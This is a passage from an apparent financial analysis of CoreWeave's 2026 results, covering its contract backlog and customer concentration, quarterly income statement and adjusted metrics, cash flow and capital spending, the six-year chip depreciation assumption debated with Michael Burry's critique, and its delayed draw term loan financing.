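The table also shows roughly when CoreWeave will need new business. Its contracts are worth at least $22.5 billion a year at the end of 2027, but they average only $19.4 billion a year over the two years from April 2028. Revenue from the contracts it had signed by March 2026 should therefore peak around the end of 2027 or early 2028 and then decline. From 2030 that revenue falls back to the pace of early 2026, and by then CoreWeave will have far more chips and buildings to pay for. Renewals and new contracts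 can fill the gap, and the backlog grew to $132.5 billion later in 2026.

Nehal Chokshi, an analyst at Northland, estimated on the May call that the backlog would use about 2 gigawatts of CoreWeave's contracted power, leaving about 1.4 gigawatts for new customers. Intrator did not dispute the estimate and said demand was strong enough for CoreWeave to choose whom to serve. But CoreWeave will owe rent on most of this capacity even if demand weakens.

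### Who owes the money

Two customers brought in 65 percent of the first quarter's revenue. The larger accounted for 45 percent, down from 72 percent a year earlier, and the other for 20 percent. CoreWeave does not name either in its filing.

The larger customer is almost certainly Microsoft, which brought in about 67 percent of revenue in 2025. Its payments grew from $707 million a year earlier to about $935 million in the latest quarter, or 45 percent of revenue. Microsoft's share fell because revenue from other customers grew faster.

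The other customer is probably OpenAI. CoreWeave attributed 38 percent of its revenue growth over the year, or about $416 million, to existing customers. Microsoft accounts for about $228 million of that, leaving $188 million for the rest. Meta was already a customer in early 2025, when it brought in less than a tenth of revenue. To reach 20 percent, it would have had to add at least $317 million, which is more than the remaining $188 million and so possible only if other existing customers had cut back sharply. OpenAI signed its first contract in March 2025 and would count as a new customer.

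Meta is CoreWeave's largest customer by future revenue. Its contracts total $35 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave, Meta Strike Latest $21 Billion Deal for AI Computing* (2026).

Microsoft's share is harder to estimate. It had about $12.8 billion of the backlog at the start of 2025 and has since received about $4.4 billion of service. That leaves $8.4 billion, plus anything it has signed for since, provided it has not cancelled anything. Subtracting Meta's $35 billion, the $30 billion limit for AI companies without an investment-grade rating, and the $10 billion from financial firms from the total backlog gives an upper figure of about $25 billion, which also includes Nvidia and all other customers.

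| Customer | Share of revenue, first quarter of 2026 | Estimated share of backlog, end of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 45% | 8–25% |
| OpenAI | 20% | About 19%, and at most 23% |
| Meta | Under 10% | Up to 35% |

The backlog shares and the customer names in the revenue column are estimates, but the overall change is clear enough. CoreWeave depended on Microsoft for most of its past revenue and will depend on Meta and OpenAI for about half of its future revenue.

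### Whether the customers will pay

Critics can argue that the backlog depends on a few companies, each with its own weakness. OpenAI relies on outside investors, while Microsoft and Meta are rich but build their own data centers and may stop renting. CoreWeave also warns in its risk factors that some customers carry heavy debts and that others may develop their own infrastructure or redesign their systems to need less of CoreWeave's.

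In reply, CoreWeave pointed to its growing list of customers. Ten had committed to spend at least $1 billion each, and by CoreWeave's count, nine of the ten leading AI companies outside China used its service. Intrator also estimated from the power the company's GPUs drew that customers used well over half of the computing for inference. He took this as a sign that they were earning money from the capacity they rented.

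CoreWeave's customer list is longer than it was, but the largest customer's share of the backlog has hardly changed. After the new order, Meta may account for about 35 percent, the same share the largest customer held in September 2025. About half of the commitments signed in the first quarter came from Meta. The largest customer is now better able to pay, since that was probably OpenAI in September. Meta earns tens of billions of dollars in profit a year, and its contracts with CoreWeave will cost it perhaps $5–6 billion a year.

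CoreWeave's 2025 and 2026 figures on creditworthiness are also not directly comparable. The 2025 figure of more than 60 percent covered customers with investment-grade ratings, while the May 2026 figure of less than 30 percent covers only AI companies and model developers without one. Because the newer figure excludes other customers without an investment-grade rating, the remaining 70-plus percent is not necessarily all investment-grade. The trading firms, with almost $10 billion, may or may not have investment-grade ratings.

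There is some direct evidence that customers have been paying. Their unpaid bills fell from $3.2 billion to $2.1 billion during the quarter, even though CoreWeave's revenue rose by a third. At the end of March, Microsoft owed about $830 million and another customer, probably OpenAI, owed about $360 million. Each amount equals roughly eleven or twelve weeks of service, so the two seem to have paid about equally promptly.

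But at the first quarter's pace, OpenAI was paying only about $1.7 billion a year. Its contracts run to 2030 and 2031, so to use them in full it will have to pay more than $4 billion a year on average, which it had not yet shown it could do.

A default by OpenAI would hurt profits much more than revenue. If OpenAI stopped paying and CoreWeave rented the same capacity to others at half the price, CoreWeave would lose about $9.5 billion in revenue, less than a tenth of the backlog, but its rent and depreciation would stay the same. At the contribution margin in the mid-20s that Agrawal described, the whole backlog would leave about $25 billion after the contracts' own costs and before interest. The default would wipe out well over a third of that. If all the AI companies without an investment-grade rating failed together, the same calculation gives a loss of up to $15 billion, or 60 percent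 of the $25 billion.

Half price may be too optimistic in that second case, because so many failures would leave a lot of idle GPUs on the market. Having more AI start-ups as customers protects CoreWeave if one of them fails, but not if overall AI spending collapses. Jane Street offers more protection against such a collapse, because it pays for computing out of trading profits.

Neither Microsoft nor Meta can escape a take-or-pay contract by building a data center, so their own construction threatens renewals much more than the existing backlog. For now, they seem to want both rented capacity and their own. Meta exercised its option to rent more from CoreWeave while it was building its own data centers. But if computing power becomes plentiful, a company with its own data centers has good reason to fill those first and let its rental contracts expire. Meta's expire in 2031 and 2032, before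 many of CoreWeave's own leases.

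## The May 2026 report, line by line

CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 rose 112 percent from a year earlier, and its operating expenses rose 120 percent. Before interest and tax, the company spent $1.07 for every dollar of revenue.

| | Q1 2026 ($ million) | Q1 2025 ($ million) | Cents per dollar of revenue, 2026 | Cents per dollar of revenue, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,078 | 982 | 100 | 100 |
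| Cost of revenue | −716 | −262 | −34 | −27 |
| Technology and infrastructure | −1,273 | −561 | −61 | −57 |
| Sales and marketing | −69 | −11 | −3 | −1 |
| General and administrative | −164 | −175 | −8 | −18 |
| Operating loss | −144 | −27 | −7 | −3 |
| Net interest | −536 | −264 | −26 | −27 |
| Other items | 24 | 22 | 1 | 2 |
| Tax | −84 | −46 | −4 | −5 |
| Net loss | −740 | −315 | −36 | −32 |

### The operating costs

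Cost of revenue is mostly data center rent, electricity and staff. Rent accounted for $249 million of the $454 million increase, and power and other utilities for $85 million. Another $60 million was depreciation of the equipment that distributes power inside the buildings.

CoreWeave's operating lease costs grew faster than its revenue, rising from $155 million to $388 million, or from 16 to 19 cents per dollar of revenue. One would expect this of a company that takes over many buildings before it can use them, though it would also happen if newer buildings cost more.

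About $1.07 billion of the $1.27 billion in technology and infrastructure expense was depreciation of servers, chips and networking equipment. Research and development cost $104 million. Depreciation also accounted for nine-tenths of the growth in technology and infrastructure expense. Across the whole company, depreciation and amortization equaled 55% of revenue, up from 45% a year earlier. That figure depends on how long CoreWeave assumes its chips will last.

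CoreWeave's gross margin is not very informative because the chips' depreciation falls under this second line instead of cost of revenue. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of revenue, fell from 73 to 66 percent over the year. If cost of revenue included the chips' depreciation, gross margin would have fallen from about 30 percent to 14 percent.

Sales and marketing grew sixfold from a small base. CoreWeave hired more salespeople and spent $23 million more on advertising and sponsorship.

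Administration is the only operating expense that shrank, because the stock market listing had raised the figure a year earlier. Employees held share awards that would pay out only if the company went public, so the listing required CoreWeave to record $177 million of pay at once, much of it under administration. Without share-based pay, administration costs rose from $52 million to $87 million.

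That one-time charge also makes the 2026 operating loss look better by comparison than it should. Without the charge, CoreWeave would have made an operating profit of $150 million in the first quarter of 2025, so its operating result worsened by about $290 million while revenue more than doubled.

### Interest and tax

CoreWeave's total interest rose from 28 to 30 cents per dollar of revenue, including interest it added to the cost of unfinished projects. Companies may account for interest this way, and it reaches the income statement later as depreciation. CoreWeave did this with $97 million of interest, up from $13 million a year earlier. The interest expense on its income statement excludes those amounts and fell from 27 to 26 cents per dollar.

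Of CoreWeave's $536 million in interest expense, $427 million came from debt and $8 million from finance leases. The remaining $100 million or so most likely came from customer prepayments and is not owed to lenders. Accounting rules treat a large, early prepayment partly as a loan from the customer, so CoreWeave records interest on it and, when it delivers the service, records more revenue than the customer paid in cash. CoreWeave paid $364 million in interest during the quarter, excluding interest added to the cost of its assets.

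CoreWeave recorded an $84 million tax charge despite its loss, but only about $5 million of that was tax for the current period. The rest is for future taxes. Tax law lets CoreWeave deduct the cost of new equipment early, which means larger tax bills later, and it must record those now. Its losses should reduce the later bills, but accounting rules let a company count that benefit only if it is likely to have enough taxable profit to use it. CoreWeave does not count most of the benefit.

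The net loss more than doubled, but the loss per share was $1.40 in both quarters because the average number of shares also more than doubled. The share count rose mainly because early investors' preferred shares became ordinary shares at the listing.

### How a $740 million loss becomes a $1,157 million profit

CoreWeave calculates its adjusted measures from the same accounts, but each measure deducts a different set of the expenses between revenue and net loss. The table follows the reconciliations in CoreWeave's results release, *Record First Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026).

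| Cost subtracted | $ million | What is left ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs such as rent, power and cash pay | 921 | 1,157 (adjusted EBITDA) |
| Depreciation and most amortization | 1,136 | 21 (adjusted operating income) |
| Share-based pay and costs of acquisitions | 165 | −144 (operating loss) |
| Net interest, less other income | 512 | −656 (loss before tax) |
| Tax | 84 | −740 (net loss) |

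Once equipped, CoreWeave's data centers bring in far more than they cost to run, as measured by adjusted EBITDA. But adjusted EBITDA fell from 62 to 56 percent of revenue in a year, so profitability was falling even before counting the cost of chips.

Adjusted EBITDA is much less useful for judging whether CoreWeave can carry its debt. At $1,157 million, it was about twice the quarter's interest expense, but CoreWeave also repaid $1,335 million of debt. Those repayments and the interest it paid in cash totaled $1.7 billion, well above adjusted EBITDA.

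Adjusted EBITDA also depends on whether CoreWeave rents or owns its data centers. The measure subtracts rent, but not the depreciation and interest on buildings the company owns. CoreWeave expected to open its first self-built data center later in 2026. As it builds more of its own sites, adjusted EBITDA will rise even if the total cost of housing the chips stays the same.

Adjusted operating income is the better measure because it includes depreciation of the chips. It fell from $163 million to $21 million, or from 17 percent of revenue to 1 percent. Apart from interest, the main expense it leaves out is $153 million of share-based pay. Excluding share-based pay made sense in early 2025, when nearly all of it was a one-time charge from the listing, but by 2026 it was an ordinary part of what CoreWeave paid its staff. The company had granted another $1.7 billion of share awards that it had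 yet to record as an expense, so the cost will continue for years. These awards use no cash, but they reduce existing shareholders' stake in the company.

CoreWeave also reported an adjusted net loss of $589 million. This measure leaves out share-based pay and acquisition costs but includes interest and tax, so it comes closest to the official result. Analysts' forecasts of the loss per share refer to this measure.

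### Where $2,984 million of cash came from

CoreWeave's operations brought in $2,984 million of cash, up from $61 million a year earlier. To get to that figure from its net loss of $740 million, the company first adds back costs that used no cash in the quarter: $1,147 million of depreciation and amortization, and $561 million of share-based pay, deferred tax and similar items. These additions turn the loss into $968 million of cash.

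The other $2,016 million, about two-thirds of the total, came from working capital, which depends on when a company and its customers pay their bills. Customers reduced their unpaid bills by $1,042 million. CoreWeave billed them $575 million more in advance than it worked off by providing service. Its own unpaid bills for operating costs grew by $960 million. Prepaid expenses and lease payments offset $561 million of these gains.

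These sources cannot supply as much cash every quarter. Customers paid CoreWeave roughly $3.7 billion while it delivered $2.1 billion of service, and part of that payment was for capacity delivered late in 2025. CoreWeave's unpaid operating bills grew by more than all of its running costs for the quarter. The company attributed the increase to the timing of payments, and it will eventually have to pay those bills.

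The $968 million is a better guide to what the business produces. It is what remains after interest on the debt, and it equals 47 cents per dollar of revenue, the same as a year earlier. CoreWeave's cash generation kept up with its growth, although its reported margins got worse. Most of the difference is depreciation, which uses no cash.

But CoreWeave paid $7,695 million for equipment in the same three months. At $968 million a quarter, it would need two years to pay for one quarter's purchases. Even with help from working capital, it was $4.7 billion short. New loans and share sales, minus repayments, covered $3.9 billion of that, including $2 billion that Nvidia paid for shares. CoreWeave took the remaining $0.8 billion from its cash reserves.

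### Why capital expenditure was only $6.8 billion

CoreWeave reported $6.8 billion of capital expenditure, about $0.9 billion less than it paid for equipment. The reported figure counts equipment when it enters service, regardless of when CoreWeave paid for it. On CoreWeave's *Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Agrawal defined capital expenditure as the increase in property and equipment before depreciation, minus the increase in construction in progress.

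The property and equipment amounts below follow the method in CoreWeave's August *Earnings Presentation* (2026). The two middle adjustments are estimates from the balance sheet.

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Cash paid for equipment | 7,695 |
| Net payment of older equipment bills | about −790 |
| Additions that needed no cash, and small differences | about +90 |
| Increase in property and equipment, before depreciation | 6,992 |
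| Increase in construction in progress | −205 |
| Capital expenditure | 6,787 |

Most of the gap comes from what CoreWeave owed suppliers at the end of 2025 for equipment they had already delivered. Its total unpaid bills fell by $1.3 billion during the quarter. Unpaid operating bills rose by nearly $1 billion, so unpaid equipment bills must have fallen by about $2.3 billion. CoreWeave paid only about $0.8 billion of that in cash. The other $1.5 billion became debt when equipment manufacturers agreed to let CoreWeave pay over several years.

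Equipment bought on those terms never appears in the line for cash spent on equipment. CoreWeave records the later payments for it as debt repayments, so an investor who looks only at the $7.7 billion will underestimate the cost of the expansion.

About $5.7 billion of the capital expenditure went to technology equipment, mainly chips and servers, and $1 billion went to equipment and improvements for data centers. Another $9.6 billion of equipment was still under construction at the end of March. That was about a quarter of CoreWeave's property and equipment, down from a third in September 2025.

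### What investors had expected

Revenue of $2.08 billion beat the $1.97 billion analysts had expected, according to SiliconANGLE's *CoreWeave ups its spending forecast as revenue guidance falls short* (2026). The adjusted loss per share was $1.12, larger than the 90 cents expected. Earnings Whispers (2026), a site that collects forecasts, had nearly the same average forecasts, $1.96 billion in revenue and a loss of 89 cents per share.

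Tax may explain most of the larger loss. CoreWeave's adjusted loss before tax was about $491 million, or 93 cents per share. The company had recorded a tax benefit in each of the two previous quarters. An analyst who expected no tax this time would have forecast a loss close to 90 cents per share, even with a roughly accurate view of the business.

The forecast for the second quarter was a bigger disappointment. Quartz (2026) reported that CoreWeave expected revenue of $2.45–2.60 billion, while analysts expected $2.69 billion. CoreWeave also forecast interest expense of $650–730 million, as much as $194 million more than in the first quarter, and adjusted operating income of only $30–90 million.

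CoreWeave still expected full-year revenue of $12–13 billion and adjusted operating income of $900 million to $1.1 billion. Analysts expected revenue of $12.5 billion, according to Benzinga (2026). CoreWeave raised the low end of its capital expenditure forecast by $1 billion, to $31 billion, because component prices had risen.

Mark Murphy, an analyst at JPMorgan, asked why a strong first quarter had not raised the forecast for the year. If the annual total stayed the same, CoreWeave would have to earn less than expected in the remaining quarters. Agrawal replied that the company had sold nearly all its 2026 capacity. It had instead raised the low end of its forecast for annualized revenue at year-end by $1 billion, to $18 billion. His answer makes sense if the $110 million of first-quarter revenue above expectations came from capacity that was ready sooner than planned. That revenue would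 then have arrived early, without indicating a better year.

CoreWeave's shares fell more than 8 percent in after-hours trading on May 7 and 11.4 percent the next day, according to the investing site Barchart. The company had kept its forecasts for the year but now expected more of the results to come in the second half. The midpoints of its forecasts implied revenue of $4.6 billion in the first half and $7.9 billion in the second. Profit would be split much more unevenly. Brent Thill, an analyst at Jefferies, calculated that the forecasts implied adjusted operating income of $81 million in the first half and $919 million in the second, and asked what made management so confident.

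Intrator answered that CoreWeave had already ordered the equipment and secured the power. The company used about 50 data centers, and no single provider supplied more than 17 percent of its active infrastructure. That spread makes a repeat of the November 2025 delay less damaging, but it offers less protection against a shortage of labor or memory chips, which Intrator listed among the limits on growth.

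### Costs that start before revenue

Agrawal blamed the thin margin on the cost of new capacity that does not yet earn revenue. Those costs include depreciation as well as rent and power, because CoreWeave starts depreciating servers during the one to two months technicians take to install them.

Intrator added that the effect depends on the company's size. Adding 300 megawatts to an existing 50 would do enormous damage to the margin, he said, while adding 50 to 2,000 would hardly matter. Agrawal expected the adjusted operating margin to be lowest in the first quarter, at 1 percent, and to return to low double digits by the fourth.

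If all of CoreWeave's revenue had earned the contribution margin of roughly 25 percent that Agrawal gave for running deployments, the company would have had about $520 million left after the contracts' own costs. Sales and administration cost $143 million excluding share-based pay, so adjusted operating income would have been about $375 million. CoreWeave reported $21 million. The early costs of new capacity would have to be about $355 million to explain the whole difference, though they could be closer to $250 million if the contribution margin also leaves out research costs.

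Active power gives a rough estimate of those costs. It rose from more than 850 to more than 1,000 megawatts during the quarter, according to CoreWeave's *1Q26 Results* (2026). Cost of revenue and technology and infrastructure together came to about $0.7 million a month per active megawatt. If 150 new megawatts earned nothing for six weeks, they cost about $160 million. CoreWeave had also added about 260 megawatts in the fourth quarter of 2025, much of it late. If all of it sat idle for a month in early 2026, it cost another $190 million.

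The explanation is plausible, but it needs either generous assumptions about idle capacity or a narrow definition of the contribution margin. It also explains much less of the net loss, since CoreWeave would still have lost about $385 million without the $355 million of early costs.

The company's record is another reason for caution. Agrawal had already told investors in August 2025 that costs ahead of revenue would have a "short-term impact" on margins. The adjusted operating margin was 16 percent then and in the third quarter, but fell to 6 percent in the fourth and 1 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Active power grew by about 26 percent in the third quarter, 44 percent in the fourth and 18 percent in the first. By Intrator's reasoning, the margin should have been lowest in the fourth quarter, when CoreWeave added the most power relative to its size. His reasoning can explain the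 lower first-quarter margin only if many of the costs of the late-2025 capacity came in 2026.

If management is right, the margin should recover in later quarters even while CoreWeave keeps growing, as long as the new capacity is small compared with the capacity already running. The two largest cost lines, which together equaled 96 cents of each dollar of revenue, should fall to about 75 or 80 cents. Depreciation should also fall as a share of revenue. If it stays around 55 cents per dollar after the new chips have been in service for several months, CoreWeave is charging too little for them or paying too much, and the margin will not recover with time alone.

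A recovery in the operating margin would still not make CoreWeave profitable. The middle of its forecast for the end of 2026 is an annual revenue pace of $18.5 billion, or about $4.6 billion a quarter. A 12 percent operating margin on that would leave $555 million, while the forecast for second-quarter interest was already around $690 million. CoreWeave would need a margin of about 15 percent to cover that interest, and more if it kept borrowing.

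## How long the chips are assumed to last

CoreWeave's largest cost in the first quarter of 2026, $1.147 billion of depreciation and amortization, depends on how many years the company expects its equipment to be useful. A longer estimate means a smaller expense each quarter.

### CoreWeave's six-year assumption

In its annual report for 2025, CoreWeave said it depreciates technology equipment, mainly servers, GPUs and networking gear, over six years. It used five years until the end of 2022, and attributed the change to improvements in hardware, software and data center design. The extra year lowered expenses for 2023 by only $20 million, because the company was still small. By early 2026, the extra year was lowering expenses by roughly $200 million a quarter.

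CoreWeave could not have based the change on its own experience, because in January 2023 it was just over five years old and had never owned a chip for six years.

CoreWeave's assumption is at the long end of the industry's range. Microsoft began assuming a six-year life for its servers in 2022, and Google's parent company did the same in 2023. Meta chose five and a half years in January 2025. That month Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. These companies also own many ordinary servers, which age more slowly than AI chips, while almost all of CoreWeave's equipment is for AI.

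CoreWeave's lenders also use six years. Their loan agreements reduce the GPUs' value to zero in equal steps over that time, according to *The Second Contract*, a newsletter article by Cape Fear Advisors (2026). This is only weak support for the six-year assumption, because the lenders expect to be repaid from the first customer's payments and would lose little if the chips were worthless in their sixth year.

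### What a shorter life would do to the results

If all $1,147 million of quarterly depreciation came from equipment with a six-year life, switching to a four-year life would raise it by half, or about $574 million a quarter. CoreWeave would charge one-fourth of the equipment's cost each year instead of one-sixth. The table leaves tax unchanged because CoreWeave cannot count most of the tax benefit of its losses.

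| Assumed life | Depreciation ($ million) | Operating result ($ million) | Net result ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2,294 | −1,291 | −1,887 |
| 4 years | 1,721 | −718 | −1,314 |
| 5 years | 1,376 | −373 | −969 |
| 6 years (as reported) | 1,147 | −144 | −740 |
| 8 years | 860 | 143 | −453 |

If CoreWeave had assumed that its chips last about seven years, it would have reported an operating profit. It would have needed to assume about 17 years to avoid a net loss, so the dispute over chip life is about how large the net loss was.

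The calculation is too simple, partly because some of the depreciation is on other assets, such as data center equipment, which CoreWeave depreciates over up to twelve years. CoreWeave (2026) reported in its first-quarter filing that its technology equipment grew from $20.9 billion to $26.6 billion during the quarter. Depreciating the average of those figures over six years gives about $990 million for the quarter, and using four years instead would add $495 million.

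An actual change of policy would raise depreciation by more than that at first, because a company that shortens an asset's assumed life spreads the remaining cost over the fewer years left and doesn't restate earlier years. Judging by the depreciation already charged, CoreWeave's equipment in service was on average about ten months into its six-year life. Switching to four years would raise the expense by nearly two-thirds, or about $630 million a quarter.

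The calculation also leaves out the $9.6 billion of construction in progress. If all of that were chips, it would add about $400 million a quarter in depreciation over six years, or $600 million over four.

None of these changes would affect CoreWeave's cash or its ability to pay its debts, which depend on how long the chips actually earn money.

### Burry's argument and the replies

Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, attacked these assumptions in late 2025. He wrote that stretching the lives of assets to raise profits was "one of the more common frauds of the modern era", as *Tech Investor Michael Burry Alleges Accounting Irregularities at Hyperscalers* reported. He put the resulting overstatement of hyperscalers' profits at $176 billion, according to Duprey (2026), in *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?*

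CoreWeave publishes its six-year assumption, and anyone can redo the calculation with another number, so "fraud" is a poor description of its accounting. Burry's economic argument is more serious. Newer chips do the same work at a lower cost, so customers will pay less for older ones even if they still work perfectly.

Running costs stay the same when the rental price falls, so earnings fall by a larger percentage than the price. In the hypothetical $1 billion contract, halving the price cuts yearly earnings after running costs by two-thirds, from $150 million to $50 million.

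Burry pointed out that Nvidia's chips have product cycles of two to three years, but an old chip does not necessarily become useless when a better one appears. Still, large buyers take the risk of obsolescence seriously. Friedman's *Buy the Rumor; Sell the News* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying he had not wanted to be stuck with "four or five years of depreciation on one generation". When Microsoft rents from CoreWeave instead of buying, it shifts some of that risk to CoreWeave.

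According to Dubach in *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter*, Nvidia replied that older chips still earn meaningful revenue. On the May 2026 call, Intrator made a similar argument for CoreWeave. He said customers buy the newest chips to train their models, later move those chips to inference, which probably needs less computing power, and then buy another generation for training. On this view, older chips stay in use after new ones arrive, at least while demand for inference keeps up with the supply of older chips.

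The two sides partly mean different things by a chip's life. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks down. Its economic life ends when it no longer earns more than it costs to run, or when a newer chip would earn more from the same space and power. The contract length is how long one customer has promised to pay. Burry's argument is about economic life, so a chip that still works after six years does not refute it.

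### What the evidence shows

Breakdowns seem to be the smaller problem. Meta recorded 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs or their memory during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips. At that pace, about 9 percent of the chips would have such a fault each year. Many faults do not destroy the chip, but if all did, only a little over half the chips would survive six years. A chip shortage cannot explain these figures, although it gives owners a reason to repair machines they might otherwise scrap. The training run covered less than two months of very heavy use, so it is weak evidence of how chips age.

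Resale prices are of limited help in estimating how long the chips will last. Duprey reports that CoreWeave cited "95% resale values" for older chips such as the A100 and H100. The figure probably refers to rental prices, since it matches the H100 contract that a customer renewed within 5 percent of the original price. CoreWeave's loan agreements also bar it from selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The value of an old chip to CoreWeave therefore depends on the rent it can earn.

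Rental prices have moved in both directions. In June 2025 Amazon cut its hourly list price for H100 machines by more than 40 percent, about two years after it began renting them out. CoreWeave's prices for older chips rose in early 2026, but Intrator said the company's A100s and H100s were sold out, so a shortage could easily explain the increase. A shift toward short rentals, which cost much more, could also explain part of it.

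Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared what customers pay for contracts of different lengths. IREN and Nscale are two other neoclouds.

| Contract length | Provider and customer | Revenue per megawatt per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | CoreWeave, various | About 40 |
| 3 years | IREN, various | More than 20 |
| 5 years | IREN, Nvidia | 18.2–18.7 |
| 5 years or more | Nscale, average | 13.45 |
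| 5 years | IREN, Microsoft | 9.7 |

CoreWeave's own backlog comes to about $10 million per megawatt a year, assuming it uses 2 gigawatts for five years. The contracts cover different chips and were signed at different times, so they are not fully comparable, but the gap is very large. If providers expected to keep earning $40 million per megawatt a year, few would commit capacity for five years at half that price or less.

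Expected price declines probably explain only part of why long contracts pay less than short rentals. Providers also accept less in return for predictable income, which helps them borrow. If expected declines were the whole reason, prices would have to fall by about 40 percent a year for short rentals to bring in only as much as IREN's contract with Nvidia. Even a much slower decline would make today's short-term prices a poor guide to what a chip will earn in its sixth year.

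The renewed H100 contract is better evidence for CoreWeave, because a customer agreed to pay for used chips. However, CoreWeave first offered H100s in 2023, so these chips were probably no more than three years old. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that AI chips' performance per dollar improves by about 30 percent a year. If rental prices had followed that trend for three years, the customer would have paid less than half the original price. The shortage probably explains much of the difference, since many customers who wanted newer chips could not get them. Customers may also pay extra to avoid the expense of moving a large running system to another provider.

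CoreWeave's A100 chips are a more direct test of the six-year assumption. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* that the company had signed A100 contracts running into 2029. That is nine years after the chip's launch, but CoreWeave was still a tiny business in 2022, so it probably bought most of its A100s around then or later. They would be about six or seven years old in 2029, which still supports the assumption.

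Tom's Hardware attributes the continued use of old GPUs to power constraints and older infrastructure. But a power shortage can also favor newer chips, which do more work with the same electricity. The case for keeping old chips is strongest in buildings that cannot cool the newest racks, because the owner has no better use for the space. As long as new data centers are scarce, customers will also pay for chips that are already running.

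Customers might stay after the shortage ends. *CoreWeave's next test* (Vellante, 2026), based on 13 interviews with customers and potential customers, concludes that scarcity brings them to CoreWeave, while performance, cost and ease of operation give them reasons to stay. That is encouraging for renewals, but the sample is small and the interviews took place during the shortage. Even customers who like the service could ask for a much lower price on old chips.

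The evidence so far supports a six-year life for the A100 and suggests the H100 has held its value well for about three years. The evidence is much weaker for the chips CoreWeave is buying now, because far more of them will come off contract at about the same time. CoreWeave had $9.1 billion of technology equipment at the end of 2024 and nearly three times as much by March 2026. In the early 2030s, inference customers would have to absorb much more old capacity from CoreWeave and everyone else who expanded than they do today.

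### The value left when a contract ends

Because the first contract's price is fixed, a fall in rental prices hurts CoreWeave mainly in the second contract. Cape Fear Advisors explains that the second contract's price has a lower limit because a provider will accept a poor offer rather than leave a powered machine idle. It also has an upper limit because the customer won't pay more than it would spend to produce its own computing.

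In the invented example, the neocloud still has to recover $100 million, one-sixth of the chips' cost, when the five-year contract ends. With running costs of $50 million a year, it could do so in one year by charging $150 million, or 75 percent of the original price, or in two years by charging half the original price. Prices could therefore fall by about 13 percent a year during the first contract without causing a loss, if the neocloud finds a customer for two more years.

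At 95 percent of the original price, the neocloud would earn back the $100 million in less than nine months. If prices instead followed Epoch AI's trend for five years, they would fall to about 27 percent of the original. The second contract would then bring in about $54 million a year, barely more than the running costs, and the neocloud would lose most of the $100 million.

The neocloud might keep the chips running even then. It owes $30 million a year in rent whether or not it uses the building, so renting out the chips for anything above the $20 million it pays for power and staff is better than shutting down. An owner may therefore never recover the cost of an old chip, even if the chip is still in use or sold out.

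The chips' value at the end of the depreciation period also matters more than the choice between four years and six. A company that depreciates chips over four years and expects to recover a third of their cost afterward reports the same yearly expense for those four years as one that uses six years and expects to recover nothing.

One-sixth of the cost of CoreWeave's $26.6 billion of technology equipment is $4.4 billion. If the contracts last four years, as CoreWeave's did on average until 2025, a third of the cost, or $8.9 billion, is still to be recovered when they end. CoreWeave's shareholders' equity, its assets minus what it owes, was $4.8 billion at the end of March 2026. *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that shareholders bear the risk of a shortfall first, because suppliers, lenders and landlords are all paid before them.

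## How CoreWeave financed its growth up to spring 2026

CoreWeave owed $24.9 billion at the end of March 2026, or $25.1 billion before subtracting borrowing costs not yet recorded as interest. Almost half was in delayed draw term loans (DDTLs), which CoreWeave secures with chips and customer contracts. The lenders take their share of the customers' payments before CoreWeave's shareholders receive any.

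### From the first draw to the parent's share

For each DDTL, CoreWeave uses a subsidiary that holds the chips and one or more customer contracts. The lenders agree to a maximum amount and a deadline. The subsidiary borrows in instalments as it installs equipment, so it doesn't pay full interest on money it cannot use yet.

The lenders finance only part of the equipment. A customer's prepayment can cover some of the rest, and the parent company must fund the remainder. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays*, found that only ordinary shares passed all three tests the loan agreements set for the parent's contribution. CoreWeave's share sales therefore matter more to its borrowing than their size suggests.

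Once the service is running, the customer's payments go through dedicated accounts and are used in a fixed order. They first cover power and other running costs, then interest and principal, then reserves, and the parent company gets what is left.

In the invented contract from the first section, for example, the customer pays $200 million a year, and running costs are $50 million. Suppose the subsidiary repays its $400 million loan in four equal yearly payments at 5.9 percent interest.

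| Each year | $ million |
|---|---|
| Customer's payments | 200 |
| Running costs | −50 |
| Interest and principal | −115 |
| Left for the parent | 35 |

Lenders judge the loan by its debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash left after running costs, divided by the interest and principal due. Here the ratio is 150 divided by 115, or 1.30.

CoreWeave's largest DDTL sets two limits on this ratio, according to *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*, an investment newsletter by tscsw that recommends betting against CoreWeave's unsecured bonds. The subsidiary can pay the parent only if it expects a ratio of at least 1.20. From June 2027, a ratio below 1.15 is a default unless the parent puts in more money.

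In the example, a 6 percent fall in revenue would stop payments to the parent, a 9 percent fall would breach the 1.15 limit, and a 17 percent fall would leave the subsidiary unable to pay its lenders from income. At 10 percent interest, the ratio would start at 1.19 and the parent would receive nothing in the first year even if everything went to plan.

Until August 2026, the customer contracts behind these loans lasted until the loans matured, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). CoreWeave therefore bore the risk of not finding another customer when a contract ended.

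### Late delivery, unpaid bills and a bankrupt parent

If CoreWeave delivers a data center late, the subsidiary may have to start repaying its loan before the customer starts paying. Under the largest DDTL, repayments for a late data center begin on a set date, even if the site has no income. The subsidiary then has to use income from other sites, its reserves or money from the parent.

After the delay of November 2025, the lenders on an earlier loan, DDTL 3.0, agreed to postpone the first test of its coverage ratio to October 2027. They also lowered the cash the subsidiary had to hold for two months and let the parent make up shortfalls without limit until late October 2026.

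tscsw treats these changes as evidence of strain, but concedes that patient lenders would do the same with a sound project. Both readings fit. The lenders had good reason to wait, because a half-finished data center is worth little to them. They also had the parent's guarantee, so their patience is weak evidence of what lenders without one would do.

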